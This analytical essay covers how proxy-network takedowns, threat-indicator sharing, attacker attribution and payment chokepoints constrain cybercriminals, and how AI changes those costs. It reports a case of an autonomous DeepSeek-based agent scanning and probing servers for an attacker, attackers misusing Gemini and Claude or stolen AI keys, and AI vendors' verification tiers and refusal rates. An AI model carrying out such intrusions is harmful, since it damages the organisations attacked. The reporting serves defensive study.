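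In January 2026, Google tried to disable the entire IPIDEA residential proxy network. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reports that more than 550 groups of attackers had used the network in a single week. Fisher (2026) reports in *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* that Google took down domains that attackers used to control devices and domains that advertised the service.

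CyberScoop reported that IPIDEA was back to nearly half strength within hours of the takedown. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites*, based on the telecommunications company's view of internet traffic, found that the network then had about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer devices for months. IPIDEA moved its devices to new servers in the spring and passed its old size in early July. If income follows traffic, losing a third of it for five months costs about 1.7 months' normal income, which would hurt most businesses but did not put IPIDEA out of business.

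The next takedown went further. On July 2, the FBI, Google, Lumen and others acted against NetNut, a network of at least 2 million devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that 316 groups of hackers had apparently used it in one week in June. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026) reports that the number of addresses visible on NetNut each hour fell from about 1.2 million to almost none in roughly 60 hours.

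Layer3, which collects data on proxy networks, then checked whether addresses seen on NetNut in its last 30 days appeared on rival networks in the following two weeks. Household addresses change often, so many would have disappeared anyway. To allow for this, Layer3 repeated the check for a date in June with no takedown.

| Days since the address was last seen on NetNut | Reappeared elsewhere, June comparison | Reappeared elsewhere after the takedown |
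|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 | 37.1% | 35.2% |

The difference is about 1.06 million of 33 million addresses, or 3 percent. Layer3 is openly hostile to Google's campaign and thinks its real purpose is to protect Google's search results from automated copying. The comparison with June doesn't depend on that opinion, but one comparison date isn't enough to tell how much these rates normally vary.

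NetNut's operator lost nearly its whole network, but attackers who rented from it could rent many of the same household connections from a competitor. For them, R was roughly the price and trouble of opening another subscription. Operators can recover in a similar way. Google Threat Intelligence Group has observed that operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from rivals and resell it. Lumen found direct connections between IPIDEA and at least four other large services, which probably helped IPIDEA recover.

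Because of these connections, disrupting one network can also damage others. NetNut's network shrank by about 15 percent when Google disrupted IPIDEA, and it never fully recovered. Another Chinese-run network lost many devices between February and May, probably because it had relied on IPIDEA to distribute its software. Google now argues for acting against several connected providers at once, which would leave their customers with fewer alternatives.

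Operators also learn from takedowns. A month after the action against IPIDEA, a network called G3Proxy rebuilt most of its systems and moved its control servers from the United States to China, apparently to make another seizure harder.

### AI and the cost of running a network

AI cannot create a household internet connection, so the attacker still has to hijack a device, pay its owner, or rent access. But AI can do some of the work of writing the software that runs the network and keeping thousands of relays working.

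Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT27, a group it links to China, used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing relays. The program was set to pass traffic through three relays in a row and supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices. Lumen found scripts and settings for Anthropic's Claude on a server connected with NetNut. These suggested that the operators were using AI to write applications and manage their systems. Neither finding shows how much labor AI saved.

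AI's largest effect might be on recovery time. If IPIDEA had rebuilt in one month instead of five, the same one-third drop in traffic would have cost it about ten days' income.

### What a shared list still does

Shared lists do hinder attackers a little at the bottom of the pyramid. Lumen examined files that a credit card thief in Vietnam had left exposed online. The thief's scripts checked each proxy address against a commercial fraud-scoring service and discarded any with a bad reputation. Defenders' records had made those addresses useless to him, but checking them took little effort and he could easily get others.

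Even when an attacker can easily replace a blocked address, a warning can protect organizations that the attacker has not yet reached. Suppose an attacker changes addresses every 24 hours. A list that arrives six hours after an address comes into use can block it for the other 18 hours, but a list that takes 30 hours is useless. If the attacker changes addresses every hour, defenders have to share them within minutes, which is practical only if the sharing is automated. Microsoft's TITAN system uses machine learning to identify malicious indicators and automatically sends them to Microsoft customers' security software.

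Quick warnings could have helped in the PaperCut campaign, where about four in five of the identified victims were hit after the first hour. But a list of the attacker's addresses would have worked only as long as the attacker kept using them.

Indicators also speed up investigations, where the attacker's ability to change them matters less because switching to a new address does not erase records of the old one. An organization that learns of a malicious address can search its old records to find out whether the attacker was there, when, and on which computers. Amazon's researchers found the Interlock campaign this way.

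Besides addresses, investigators can share details of attackers' tools, which sit higher on the pyramid because they are harder to replace. After studying NetNut, Google passed technical details of its relay software to other companies, researchers and police, and had Android's built-in protection disable apps known to contain it. Google had also found more than 600 apps with code connected to IPIDEA. Makers of these apps often reuse the same block of relay code, so a defender who can recognize that block doesn't need a separate fingerprint for every app.

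Blocking a household's IP address can also hurt the person who lives there. Layer3 Intel says Google Search now uses a milder response, giving puzzles to new visitors from known proxy addresses. This makes automated use slower and more expensive without locking out the household.

### The US sharing program

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program has shared indicators among agencies, companies and foreign partners since 2016. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 88 in 2023, then rose to 105 in 2024. These figures probably understate the program's reach, because some participants are industry centers that pass information on to others.

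The number of indicators followed a different pattern from the number of participants. It rose from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, mainly because one company joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators available to all participants. Dependence on a single participant had already hurt the program in 2022, when one federal participant stopped sharing and the number of indicators in the collection for government agencies fell by 99 percent.

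The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of protection. The program costs about $1 million a month, or a little over a dollar for each indicator shared in 2024, while an attacker can make a new file fingerprint for almost nothing. Department of Energy officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that large numbers of indicators were causing "information-sharing fatigue" in the department and among its industry partners.

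Participants who spoke to the homeland security inspector general found the program useful, but only ten of the 135 approached gave feedback, and all ten were private organizations.

### The law behind it

Companies can share indicators without a special law, but their lawyers may worry about lawsuits or revealing secrets. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by limiting liability for sharing, exempting shared material from public-records requests, and letting companies share without giving up legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

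The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Wiley Connect, 2026) reports that the president signed a renewal on February 3, 2026, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A later stopgap extended the law to December 11, 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

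The uncertainty may itself reduce sharing. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, as saying that some organizations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. This is one executive's account, and it doesn't show how many stopped or what others missed as a result.

The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to adopt the ten-year renewal. They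 argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders need to share information faster and can do so only with legal certainty.

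## Does identifying the attacker still deter?

An organization can block an address on a shared list without knowing who was using it. Publicly naming the attacker can also hurt them in two ways. The published evidence describes the group's tools and habits, so the group has to replace them or risk being recognized next time. The people behind the attack, and any government that employs them, can also face criminal charges, sanctions or retaliation.

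AI can make it easier for a group to rebuild its software after being exposed, but it doesn't directly weaken legal penalties such as arrest warrants. Easier replacement can still make punishment less likely, because investigators have to identify someone before a court or government can act, and many of their clues come from things attackers reuse.

### How analysts identify a group

Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which exposed the Chinese espionage group of that name, relied on most of the usual clues. Mandiant connected attacks on 141 organizations through shared tools and servers, and traced them to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Mandiant watched the intruders connect to their servers 1,905 times. In more than 97 percent of cases, they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to Simplified Chinese, according to the summary *Analysis has led us to conclude that APT1 is likely government-sponsored*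 (2013). The targets also matched the unit's main focus, which was spying on English-speaking countries. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World* (Essner, 2014), a Mandiant presentation, lists further evidence from Chinese military documents, China Telecom and the invented identities used to register the group's servers.

Analysts also look at the hours when attackers work, and governments can add informants and intercepted messages.

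| Clue | Depends on reuse? | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Large, because a model can write a replacement with no link to earlier attacks |
| Servers and domains | Yes | Small, because new ones were already cheap and attackers still have to rent them |
| Working hours | No | Small while people direct the attack, larger if software runs unattended |
| Language | No | Mixed, because a model can write in any language but people often instruct it in their own |
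| Choice of targets | No | Little, because it follows from what the attacker wants |
| Informants and intercepted messages | No | Little |

Even before AI, most groups had few distinctive habits. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, searched two public databases for behavior unique to one group. In ATT&CK, which covers 152 prominent groups, 34 percent of groups had a technique that no other listed group used, and 73 percent had unique software. In Malpedia, which covers 800 groups, only 24 percent had unique software. Even after the researchers combined the databases and added data from published reports on more techniques and on the flaws that groups exploited, 64 percent of groups had nothing unique.

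The databases date from 2024 and early 2025, so AI probably explains little of this overlap. Some of it reflects how little has been reported about obscure groups. An unusual combination of common habits can also still identify a group. But in ATT&CK, a group's software was about twice as likely as its techniques to set it apart, and software is the easiest thing for AI to change.

### What happened to APT1

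Mandiant published its report on APT1 on the evening of February 18, 2013, with more than 3,000 indicators. Essner's slides show that the group reacted the next day by taking domains out of use, changing registration details, removing tools from victims' computers and planting new back doors. By May it had abandoned most of the infrastructure Mandiant had disclosed, according to SecurityWeek's *China's APT1 Changing Tactics, Rebuilding*.

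*The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020), a study by Columbia SIPA graduate students, counts 33 days without intrusions and 153 days before activity returned to normal. Mandiant compared 2013 with the three previous years and found that APT1 resumed work unusually late after the New Year holidays, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014). APT12, another Chinese group exposed that winter, took about 150 days to recover.

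APT1 changed as little as it could. Help Net Security's *APT1 is back, attacks many of the initial U.S. corporate targets* reports that after a few months the group was operating at 60 to 70 percent of its former level, with nearly the same malware and some of the same victims. It did not change the indicators that Mandiant had kept private. Essner concluded that such groups "only adjust disclosed portions", which means that defenders also lose the use of any clue they publish.

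Mandiant's accounts conflict on whether the report affected other groups. In May 2013 the company had seen no significant change in the roughly 20 other Chinese groups it tracked. According to Essner's 2014 slides, all suspected China-based groups had reacted together. If the slides are right, exposing one group can briefly slow a whole country's espionage.

In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five members of APT1, and all recognizable activity by the group ended. The Columbia team thinks the charges contributed, but that China probably reassigned the staff and their targets to other units. China's president was also centralizing military hacking and campaigning against corruption at the time, which may have contributed too.

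Reused code can mislead investigators as well as help them. McAfee's *'Operation Oceansalt' Attacks South Korea, U.S., and Canada* (2018) described new malware that shared about 21 percent of its code with a program APT1 had used in 2010, although the old source code had never been public. The Washington Times (2018) reports that McAfee thought APT1's return unlikely. Another group might have received the code by agreement or through a leak, or someone might have used it to cast suspicion on China.

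The Columbia team mainly attributes APT1's long disruption to its custom software, which took time and skill to rebuild. If that is right, a similar group could recover much faster with AI. Some attackers were already fast in 2014, when Essner described tools and infrastructure being completely replaced within two days.

### Do exposed groups change their behavior?

The Columbia team studied eight prominent groups and found that public exposure often caused short-term trouble but rarely lasting disruption. APT10, another Chinese group, stopped for seven to ten weeks after a 2017 report, which was coordinated with victims so that they could remove the intruders together. The Iranian group APT34 lost eight to ten weeks after a leak revealed its tools and linked members to their online identities. The Russian group APT29 seemed unaffected, and sometimes became more active after a report.

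Cobalt, a criminal group that robbed banks, had little to lose from exposure. It built each piece of malware to be used once, against one bank, and researchers usually described an operation after it was over. Replacing a tool must have cost Cobalt little enough, relative to what it stole, that it could afford to discard each one.

Public reports generally stopped seriously disrupting attackers around 2014, when groups began to develop new tools continuously instead of waiting for someone to expose the old ones. APT10, for example, paused for months to rebuild after a report in 2013, but reports in 2015 and 2016 had little effect because the group was already developing replacements. AI speeds up a change that was already under way and extends it to groups that could not afford a permanent development team.

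The study is limited because it covers famous groups, relies on public information and interviews, and has no comparison with similar groups that nobody exposed. A pause after a report could be a coincidence, and a group that seems to have vanished may have become unrecognizable.

### Do AI-built tools make groups look alike?

In *GREYVIBE*, Hassan Nejad of the security company WithSecure describes a group that has attacked Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025 and uses AI at nearly every stage. Hassan Nejad suggests that newly generated tools may help the group avoid links to its past work. WithSecure found no definite connection with any known group. One of the group's programs also appeared in apparently unrelated criminal attacks, which made it less useful for telling attackers apart.

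The attackers still left other clues. The developers wrote comments and control panels in Russian and set their computers to Moscow time, and over several months the intruders kept Moscow working hours. Their targets and pretexts fit Russian intelligence interests in the war. WithSecure could therefore link the campaigns to each other and to Russia's interests, but it could not establish whether the attackers were state employees, criminals working under state direction or a mixture.

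AI also helped the investigators. One of the group's programs, probably written using a model, had design flaws that let WithSecure watch some of the group's operations for a long time.

A distinctive tool becomes weaker evidence of who carried out an attack when other groups start using it. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 percent chance that a certain group carried out an attack. They then find a tool that appears in 90 percent of that group's attacks and 3 percent of everyone else's, which raises the probability to 77 percent. If the tool instead appeared in 45 percent of other groups' attacks, finding it would raise the probability to only 18 percent. Two more clues, each three times as common in the suspected group's attacks as in others', would then raise it to 67 percent.

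That recovery requires the extra clues to be independent, and often they aren't. Russian-language comments and Moscow working hours both fit many groups in Moscow, so the second clue adds little to the first. Uncertain attribution also helps less obvious suspects, since a victim who can't tell several groups apart may blame the one with the worst record.

Publicly available attack systems, like shared tools, are weak evidence of who used them. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a suspected China-linked attacker using two such systems, both run by AI agents, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Anyone could have downloaded those systems, so the suspicion of a Chinese link presumably rests on other evidence.

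Analysts may also have to stop treating high-quality attack tools as a sign of a large organization. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a framework for attacking Linux systems that the researchers first thought a coordinated team had spent months building. One developer had built it with a commercial AI coding tool. The developer's plan allotted 30 weeks of work to three teams, but a working version was ready in under a week, and the code ran to more than 88,000 lines. The researchers learned this only because the developer had left internal files exposed. An investigator who infers a government sponsor from the quality of a tool could now accuse the wrong party.

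### A model's style and a person's identity

Investigators can know that a model wrote a program without knowing who asked for it. Human programmers leave traces in how they name things, indent code and use spaces. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) cites research that found these traces persist across projects and programming languages, though they become less reliable when someone reformats or disguises the code. When a model writes the program, much of the style comes from the model.

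*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90 percent accuracy in telling which of 20 models wrote a program. But if half of 100 suspected groups use the identified model, even a perfect test leaves 50 suspects. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying families of related models instead, which would usually leave even more suspects.

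In May, Google's analysts caught an AI-written exploit before criminals could use it. They did not believe Google's own model, Gemini, had written it, but they could not tell from its style who had typed the request.

Malware made with AI sometimes retains traces of the person behind it. Arctic Wolf, a security company, examined 22,331 malicious files from February 2025 to February 2026 that matched its rules for detecting AI involvement. The files formed recognizable clusters by language, workflow and type of malware. Russian-language samples were the most mature, and some contained Russian instructions to the model. Portuguese and Brazilian samples often had emoji in the comments, and Turkish developers had generated tools for testing antivirus software one module at a time. Some files had "DeepSeek" in their names, or contained source references that the model had inserted while searching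 the web.

These clusters mostly identify communities rather than people. A leftover instruction in Portuguese is a clue to who wrote it, but a DeepSeek file name fits anyone who used DeepSeek. Arctic Wolf warns that a state group and an ordinary criminal using the same model leave the same marks, hiding differences that analysts used to rely on. Arctic Wolf connected only about 1.4 percent of the files with known groups or targeted attacks. That figure doesn't show how often attribution fails, because most of the files apparently came from unknown or less skilled developers whom nobody had been tracking.

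The collection also leaves out any malware whose AI origin was invisible, as VoidLink's was, so code without marks of AI use was not necessarily written by a person. Unmitigated Risk argues that these marks are themselves becoming camouflage, as in the malware padded with generated filler code.

### What AI companies know

The company that runs the model may know who sent a request, because its records can include the request's text, the time, the user's internet address and the payment details. Google Threat Intelligence Group has linked Gemini requests to named state groups, including APT27, which used the model to work on its relay software. Such records can show what a group is trying to build before any victim sees it, so they can link a person to a tool even if the tool is new.

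A request can also reveal how dangerous a user is. Anthropic found that the techniques users ask about distinguish the highest-risk attackers, but the platform they use to reach the model does not. It expects requests to become less informative as more attackers learn to use AI for the same techniques. The highest-risk attackers will then differ in the software they build around the model to carry out a whole attack, and a provider may see only part of that software.

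An account may also lead to the wrong person if it belongs to a reseller or the attacker is using a stolen key. Investigators can sometimes still identify the attacker, as Anthropic did when it traced the stolen-key campaign described earlier to a single activist.

If attackers run a model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what they asked. A hosting company may know who rented a machine, but not necessarily what the model did on it. Investigators then have to rely on traces in the victim's systems or on files the attackers expose.

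In early 2026 this gap was smaller than it might have seemed. Check Point Research found that criminals were interested in running models privately to avoid bans and moderation, but were unimpressed with the results. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of attack tools called private models "more of a burden than something productive". GLM-5.3 came out several months later, so provider records probably cover a shrinking share of serious attacks.

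Provider records are also hard for outsiders to check. A company may have enough evidence to ban a user, but a court may refuse to impose a punishment if the company keeps its methods secret, as in WhatsApp's contempt case against NSO.

### Punishing people

Some of the strongest arguments for attribution concern people rather than tools. A group can have new malware within days, but a person facing US charges may have to spend years avoiding countries that would extradite them. The Columbia team expects charges to deter contractors more than government employees, because contractors often have other business and reasons to travel, while intelligence officers have to follow orders.

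APT10 disappeared after the United States charged two suspected members in December 2018, much as APT1 had four years earlier. The Columbia team thinks both groups' personnel probably moved to other Chinese groups. For the officials who planned the spying, then, the charges may have meant a few ended careers and some reorganization. According to *Attribution by Indictment*, Chinese theft of trade secrets reportedly declined after the first charges in 2014, but the cause is unclear, and early declarations of success seem to have been premature.

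Elsewhere, the effect of identifying attackers varied with what they wanted. APT28, a Russian military group, stopped for about three months after charges in 2018 and then resumed. North Korea's hackers continued after charges the same year. They rarely travel to countries that would extradite them, and their government already faces so many sanctions that another accusation adds little.

*Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines charges against people the United States is unlikely to arrest. From case studies of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, it concludes that being labeled a criminal tends to deter attackers who seek status and, less directly, those who seek excitement. It tends not to deter attackers who want money, because they care more about arrest or lost income than about reputation, and either is hard to bring about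 from abroad. Experts interviewed by TechTarget similarly said that charges hamper state groups but had not reduced attacks.

Charges may still be worthwhile for other reasons that don't depend on the accused losing a tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) lists several, including disrupting the relationship between governments and the hackers they hire, supporting joint action with other countries and building international norms.

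AI can make punishment a weaker deterrent by making the evidence less certain. In the earlier example from Schechter and Smith's model, a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 penalty costs a thief an average of $1,000 per theft. If AI-generated tools halve the chance of identifying and convicting the thief, the average falls to $500, even though the penalty is unchanged.

AI may also make individual attackers easier to replace. Mandiant named one suspected member of a small group of highly capable developers within APT1. Losing such a person used to mean losing rare skill. If a less experienced officer using an AI model can do much of the same work, an indictment still harms the person it names but does less damage to the government that employs them.

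But AI also brings in attackers who may be easier to punish. Most of the developers in Arctic Wolf's collection were not established state hackers, and many left careless traces in their code. A beginner who lives in a country with an extradition treaty, uses a commercial model and pays with their own card has far more to fear from being identified than a state hacker in Pyongyang.

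## What is still scarce for attackers, and can defenders make them spend it?

An attacker with plenty of exploits, accounts and servers still has to choose victims, navigate unfamiliar networks and get something of value out of them. The slowest step limits the harm. Suppose a criminal can break into 400 networks a week, has time to explore five of them and can collect money from three. If free exploits doubled the break-ins to 800, the criminal would still collect from only three victims. An AI agent that explored 200 networks a week wouldn't help either until the criminal could collect from more victims.

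If real attacks work like this, the falling price of exploits matters less than it seems to, and defenders can still hinder attackers by making their slowest step slower.

### Why most flaws and most people escape

Attackers leave most of the flaws they could exploit unused. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin compares about 4,000 flaws rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 that the US cybersecurity agency added that year to its catalog of flaws attackers are known to use, a ratio of 17 to one. The comparison is rough because the catalog also includes older and less severe flaws and misses attacks that nobody noticed. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest, and expects the gap to disappear as AI writes the exploits.

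Lack of time may not be the whole explanation. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley (2014) considers the similar puzzle of why most of the two billion internet users of the time escaped regular harm despite ignoring most security advice. Even two million attackers would have been outnumbered 1,000 to one, so they could not have given each user much attention. Attacks must also bring in more on average than they cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money, so many people escape because attacking them is unprofitable.

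The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If attackers skip a flaw because the exploit takes too long to write, a model that writes it for them removes that obstacle. But the model changes little if they skip the flaw because the affected machines hold nothing they can sell.

Herley shows how hard it can be to find profitable victims. Some attacks, such as spam, cost little more when they reach more people. Others take effort for each victim, and these pay only if the attacker can pick good victims in advance. Let d be the share of potential victims who would be profitable, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. When d is small, the attacker needs some visible sign that is about

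T / d

times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the sign must be 500 times as common. Few tests are that good. Herley gives the example of mammograms, which detect 94 percent of cancers and give a false alarm for 6.5 percent of healthy women, a ratio of about 14.5.

AI can weaken this limit without getting any better at picking victims. In an invented example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, who yields $10,000, and each attack costs $500 in labor. The attacker breaks even if one attack in 20 succeeds. If an agent cuts the cost to $5, one in 2,000 is enough, so a sign used to pick victims needs to be only about five times as common among profitable victims as among other people. At 50 cents, the attacker can profitably attack everyone without looking for a sign.

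Chauvin expects low- and medium-value targets to be worst affected, and thinks AI-run intrusions might make cybercrime cost vulnerable people at least ten times as much.

### An agent that exposed its own files

In one case, investigators at Unit 42 could compare an AI agent's attacks with those its operator ran by hand. They traced both to a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai, who ran a DeepSeek model inside an open-source agent program and sent it orders through Telegram. They recovered the log of a session from May 7, 2026, and found no instructions from the attacker after the initial task.

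The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit, found 84 installations online and identified one running a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it depended on settings the target did not have. The agent then decided Langflow was not worth pursuing, compared ten families of software by how widely people used them, and searched for popular new exploits.

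The agent settled on n8n, a program that automates routine office tasks, with about 25,000 installations visible in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a form that accepted file uploads without a login. One of the three had forms, but they all required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other installations without finding a usable form, and the recovered log ends there.

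The attacker's own campaigns, which used conventional scanning and scripts, did better. The attacker took data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages access to company networks, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming tool. The attacker also spent several days targeting a Malaysian government body, adjusting the exploit's settings and returning through a proxy.

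Unit 42 calls these campaigns manual, but AI may have helped with them. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding agent access to the folders used to develop exploits, and no record survives of what, if anything, it did there.

The DeepSeek agent also exposed the operation when, in response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the attacker's home folder instead of a separate one. This made access keys, target lists, scripts and the agent's own logs visible. The attacker had been careful elsewhere, for example by emptying exploit folders after use, so they probably would not have made this mistake alone.

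Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. But the agent found no such target, and only after it had started probing did it find out that the exploit needed an open form. Someone who knew how companies usually set up n8n might have checked that first. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes, but that estimate seems high for a sample of 100 addresses.

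One failed session is also weak evidence about what agents can do now. Less than four months later, the PaperCut attacker's agents, also running on a DeepSeek model, broke into hundreds of organizations.

### Attention and knowledge after a break-in

Even the PaperCut attacker took full control of only 12 networks, at least partly because there were so many break-ins to follow up. If exploring a network takes eight hours of skilled work, exploring 400 takes 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks. If victims find and remove the intruder within a week, one person has time to explore only five networks. An AI agent that needs no supervision could explore all 400 at once.

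Chauvin distinguishes learning about a live network from writing an exploit, which an attacker can do offline. Inside the network, the intruder has to find out which server holds the valuable data, which accounts can reach it and what normal activity looks like, and a wrong guess may set off an alarm. The network's owner already knows most of this. *Sludge for Good* (Dykstra, Shortridge and colleagues, 2025) describes this knowledge as an advantage that defenders can use by giving intruders false information.

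Agents are improving quickly at long attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 7 percent of the time. If the improvement is real, it could have come from a small gain at each step. Assuming 32 equally difficult and independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 95 percent to 99 percent.

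Skilled attention will therefore probably be the first of these to stop being scarce. For weakly defended networks with common software, AI may largely remove this limit within a year or so. Knowledge of a particular victim should stay scarce longer, because a model can't learn a company's private arrangements from public text. It has to search for them, which gives defenders a chance to notice. Stolen documents will shorten that search, since an agent can read a company's internal manuals much faster than a person can.

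### Turning access into money

Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so thieves with stolen bank passwords rely on money mules, people who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on by a method that banks can't reverse. Herley writes that transfers to a mule start to bounce after the first one or two. A gang with 50 mules can therefore complete at most 100 thefts, whether it has 1,000 stolen passwords or a million. This limit would explain why stolen credentials reportedly sold for a fraction of a cent per dollar in the account.

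The spam trade had a similar limit. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam, followed its links and made more than 100 test purchases from sites selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software. Sellers could easily get new domains and web hosting, but just three banks handled the card payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

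A seller who lost a domain could register another in minutes, but replacing a bank took longer and cost more because the seller had to find another one willing to process payments for an illegal business. *Priceless* (2012), by McCoy and colleagues, found that complaints from brand owners could get sellers' merchant accounts closed and seriously disrupt their business. In the terms used for exploits, R was low for domains and high for banks, so closing bank accounts did much more damage.

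This worked because the payments passed through a few banks that depended on the card networks. Ransomware gangs avoid those banks by demanding cryptocurrency. When Herley wrote, ransomware was just one possible way to make money from hacked computers. By 2021, according to Dykstra and colleagues, one ransomware operator, Trickbot, had reportedly invested more than $20 million in its business in one year.

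Governments can still make it harder for such gangs to move and spend money. Rob Joyce, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in 2022 that ransomware had declined early that year partly because sanctions on Russia had made it harder for criminals there to pay for Western servers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which prompted the sanctions, may also have disrupted the gangs directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the sanctions caused.

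AI might help recruit mules, since it can carry on thousands of conversations at once, as the dating-app studio's fake personas did. Chauvin also expects agents to earn more from each victim by tailoring their attacks. But a model can't stop a bank from reversing a transfer, and more mules give police more people to question. The payment limit could last for years for theft from bank accounts, but it is already weaker for extortion and hardly exists for spies and saboteurs.

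### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies directly control one scarce resource, access to their most capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work because the same abilities help attackers and defenders. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program for defenders of important software. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that the company did not have safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone, and knew of no other developer that did.

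Anthropic and OpenAI now sort users into tiers by checking who they are and what they do. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can qualify | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
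| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | General models without the usual security filters |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organizations doing advanced research | Models trained for security work, with fewer refusals |

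The difference between tiers can be large. In August OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting past a login check. The Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of them. The general model completed 1.5 percent with its filters on. In the Blue tier, without those filters, it completed only 2 percent because the model itself still refused. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

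The newest models are even more restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name, released on November 5, as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concerns about misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same setup. An attacker without access to GPT-6 Cyber therefore loses a lot of capability, at least for now.

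### How hard the checks are to pass

An identity that passes these checks is much harder to replace than an ordinary account, which may cost less than a dollar. For Red Team access, Anthropic requires a small testing firm without recognized credentials to have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Applicants must also show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. If Anthropic bans a fake firm, a newly registered replacement wouldn't qualify for at least a year, though an attacker could register several firms in advance.

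AI makes it easier to forge a certificate or a convincing website. But Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, such as a public registry, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough. Better forgeries won't get attackers into a registry they don't control, so trusted identities of this kind may stay scarce for years.

Theft is a more immediate danger. The attackers who used stolen AI access in earlier campaigns didn't need to pass any check themselves. Anthropic makes approved organizations replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 its Defense tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI began requiring physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts on September 1. A one-week key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. That is ample time for a break-in, so the companies also have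 to monitor what approved users do.

Other companies' products create further openings for attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and Cisco build its security models into products and services for their customers. Anthropic is stricter. It requires separate approval for each product and doesn't yet approve products whose customers can give the model instructions directly.

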